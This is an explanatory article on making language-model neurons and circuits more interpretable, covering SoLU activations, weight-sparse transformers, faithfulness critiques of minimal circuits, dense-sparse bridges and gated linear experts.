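SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of inputs to a layer's neurons, and the multiplication is entry by entry. A common activation function, GeLU, is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x), so each neuron's value depends only on its own input. With SoLU, the softmax weights add up to one across the layer, so a neuron with a large input suppresses the others:

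| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The last two inputs both have length 4. The output has length 3.8 when the input lies along one neuron, but only 1 when it is spread over four. This encourages features to align with neurons during training.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the activation function. The resulting models, which had up to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size and trained less than 1% slower.

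The researchers tested interpretability on 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models, with 1 to 64 layers, and 60 from each of five matching ordinary models. Some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes per neuron to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

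In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%, or about 25 neurons and 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs, so SoLU may not account for the whole improvement.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. But the ordinary 64-layer model scored about as well as the smaller ordinary models, which counts against this explanation.

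The ratings of the ordinary models are also a rough test of whether neurons become harder to interpret as models grow. The share of neurons that passed stayed near a third in models ranging from one layer to 64. With only 60 neurons per model, the test could have missed a change of ten percentage points, and the ratings covered only strong activations.

SoLU also helped the researchers study layers where they had previously made almost no progress. In early layers, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in one model's last layer activated on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers".

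They later became more pessimistic about the rating test, because a design can make strong activations clearer without doing the same for weaker ones.

### Features that pass through the normalisation

The LayerNorm that restored performance can also undo the suppression. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, and a feature gives four of them an input of 1 and the rest 0. SoLU reduces the four values to 0.18. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1 for those four neurons and −1 for the others, just as it would have without SoLU.

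But if a fifth neuron has an input of 6, the first four end up only about 0.003 above the inactive ones. So a feature spread over several neurons can still have a large effect, but only when no single neuron is strongly active. Researchers who inspect the values before the LayerNorm could easily overlook such a feature.

LayerNorm removes any factor that all the neurons share, including the denominator of the softmax. A model with the activation function x · exp(x) would therefore produce the same output, and the denominator changes only the activation values that researchers inspect.

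To look for hidden features, a researcher on Elhage and colleagues' team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. He did not sort the examples blind, and he studied only this neuron in detail, but the team had the same impression from looking at various others.

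"Softmax Linear Units" presents the loss and recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread over several neurons, and recovered when LayerNorm let them through. But the LayerNorm was originally added to control the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects could also explain some of the recovery.

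### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between units instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero in most places in the model.

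A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many coordinates. The constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating its axes would make most of the zero weights nonzero and so violate the constraint.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when all other units were fixed at their average values. The units were neurons, coordinates inside attention heads, and the coordinates that each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) with the same loss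 on its training data. Removing a circuit's units from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

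The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine of them. Some but not all of the units had the same meaning throughout the training text.

Another circuit determines whether a list is nested. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which suggests that the model should fail on long lists. The complete sparse model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

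This circuit was also harder to isolate. Its six main units have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without first choosing the task.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

A search for the smallest circuit that performs a task can find one that works differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then ran the same search on a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", and found a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten units.

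In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. Many of the circuits used the shortcut and almost always failed on those sentences.

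Normalisation was part of the problem. Removing most units reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies what the remaining units contribute. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its original value, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss, and these larger circuits did not always generalise better.

Drori set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits, so his results might overstate the problem with Gao and colleagues' circuits. He blames the method used to search for circuits rather than weight-sparse training. The bracket experiment avoids this objection because it tested the complete model.

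Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual MLP weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule to identify those tokens. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

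| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, also dense | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. It suggests that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test, and the test doesn't show how many neurons have a single meaning.

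### The cost of sparse weights, and bridges to dense models

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors work most efficiently on dense blocks of numbers, so they gain little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix. Many neurons also stop activating during training.

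In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside of the method, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean. He and his colleagues therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and the dense model before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translations, as well as good predictions when one model started a computation and the other finished it.

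The researchers tested this on small four-layer models. In the sparse model, they changed a coordinate that represented the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon.

This shows that a change in the sparse model can translate into a meaningful change in the dense one, but the two models may still compute the answer in different ways, since many circuits could use the same information. The researchers also chose both coordinates by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

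### Choosing a few neurons for each token

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, started from the mixture-of-experts design and reduced each expert to a single neuron. In each layer, a gating network scores the neurons in 16 groups and selects the best eight from each group, so 128 neurons act on each token. If z is the layer's input, the output is

y = Σ g_i w_out,i (w_in,i · z)

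where g_i is the gating score of neuron i and the sum includes only the selected neurons. The neurons themselves are linear. Once the gating network has chosen them and set their scores, the whole layer amounts to multiplying z by one matrix. The selection still distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, because mixing two neurons would change the output whenever the gating network chose only one of them.

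Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so the gating network arranges each group in a grid and scores the rows and columns. Under the paper's scaling rule, a model with about four billion parameters has 10,000 neurons per group, which requires only 200 scores. As a side effect, neurons in the same row or column tend to be active together, so their position in the grid partly determines which neurons work together.

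Schug compared this design with two kinds of dense MLP and two mixture-of-experts designs, training each with the same number of arithmetic operations. The models had up to four billion parameters. The new design lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, across the amounts of training compute tested. Adding an activation function to the neurons made predictions worse. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, it raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function.

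These were small training runs. One Nvidia H100 chip at peak speed could do the arithmetic for the largest in under two hours. Runs with the same number of operations can also take different amounts of time, because current chips run dense computations more efficiently than sparse ones.

Schug tested interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. He compared the whole pattern of gating scores at each token with patterns in other stories, and did not try to describe individual neurons. The pattern for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the pattern for "Max" resembled those for other names. For "wore", the closest matches had no obvious connection.

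He also copied gating scores between sentences about different nouns, such as "The turtle was", which is often followed by "slow" in the stories. This moved the model's prediction part of the way towards the usual adjective for the noun the scores came from. The effect was stronger when he copied the scores at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it processes the noun.

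The gating patterns therefore affect the output and are related to meaning. But Schug did not run the same tests on an ordinary model, where similar words may also produce similar activations. The study does not show that the new neurons are easier to interpret individually.

### What this suggests about ordinary models

Ordinary models seem hard to interpret partly because of their design. SoLU models with up to 40 layers predicted text as well as ordinary ones, but more of their neurons seemed to have a clear meaning when strongly active. The features that SoLU hid suggest that it moved some of the difficulty elsewhere, which fits superposition. The extra compute needed for sparse weights is weaker evidence about the source of the difficulty, because much of it may come from unsuitable hardware and inefficient training.

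Making activations sparse is not enough by itself to make neurons interpretable. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron could be active at a time, and Gao and colleagues found that too much activation sparsity worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. Some units in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models still had several functions. They suggest that a little sharing of units between functions may be useful to any model, or that much wider models might eliminate it.

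None of these designs has clearly produced more interpretable neurons in a model as large as today's leading systems. SoLU was used in a model with 50 billion parameters, but most of its benefit had disappeared at that size. Gao and colleagues have not yet found a way to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they consider their method infeasible for fully interpreting the most advanced models. They propose building interpretable models with capabilities up to those of GPT-3, or training a bridged sparse model to explain only one important behaviour of a larger model, such as deception.

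Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may be a more practical option, since companies already use them to save computation. Schug cites a 2026 study in which the neurons in these models became less polysemantic as the models used a smaller share of their experts per token. This is consistent with the better results for word pairs in Gemma 4, although neither finding separates the effect of selecting fewer experts from the effect of having more neurons.
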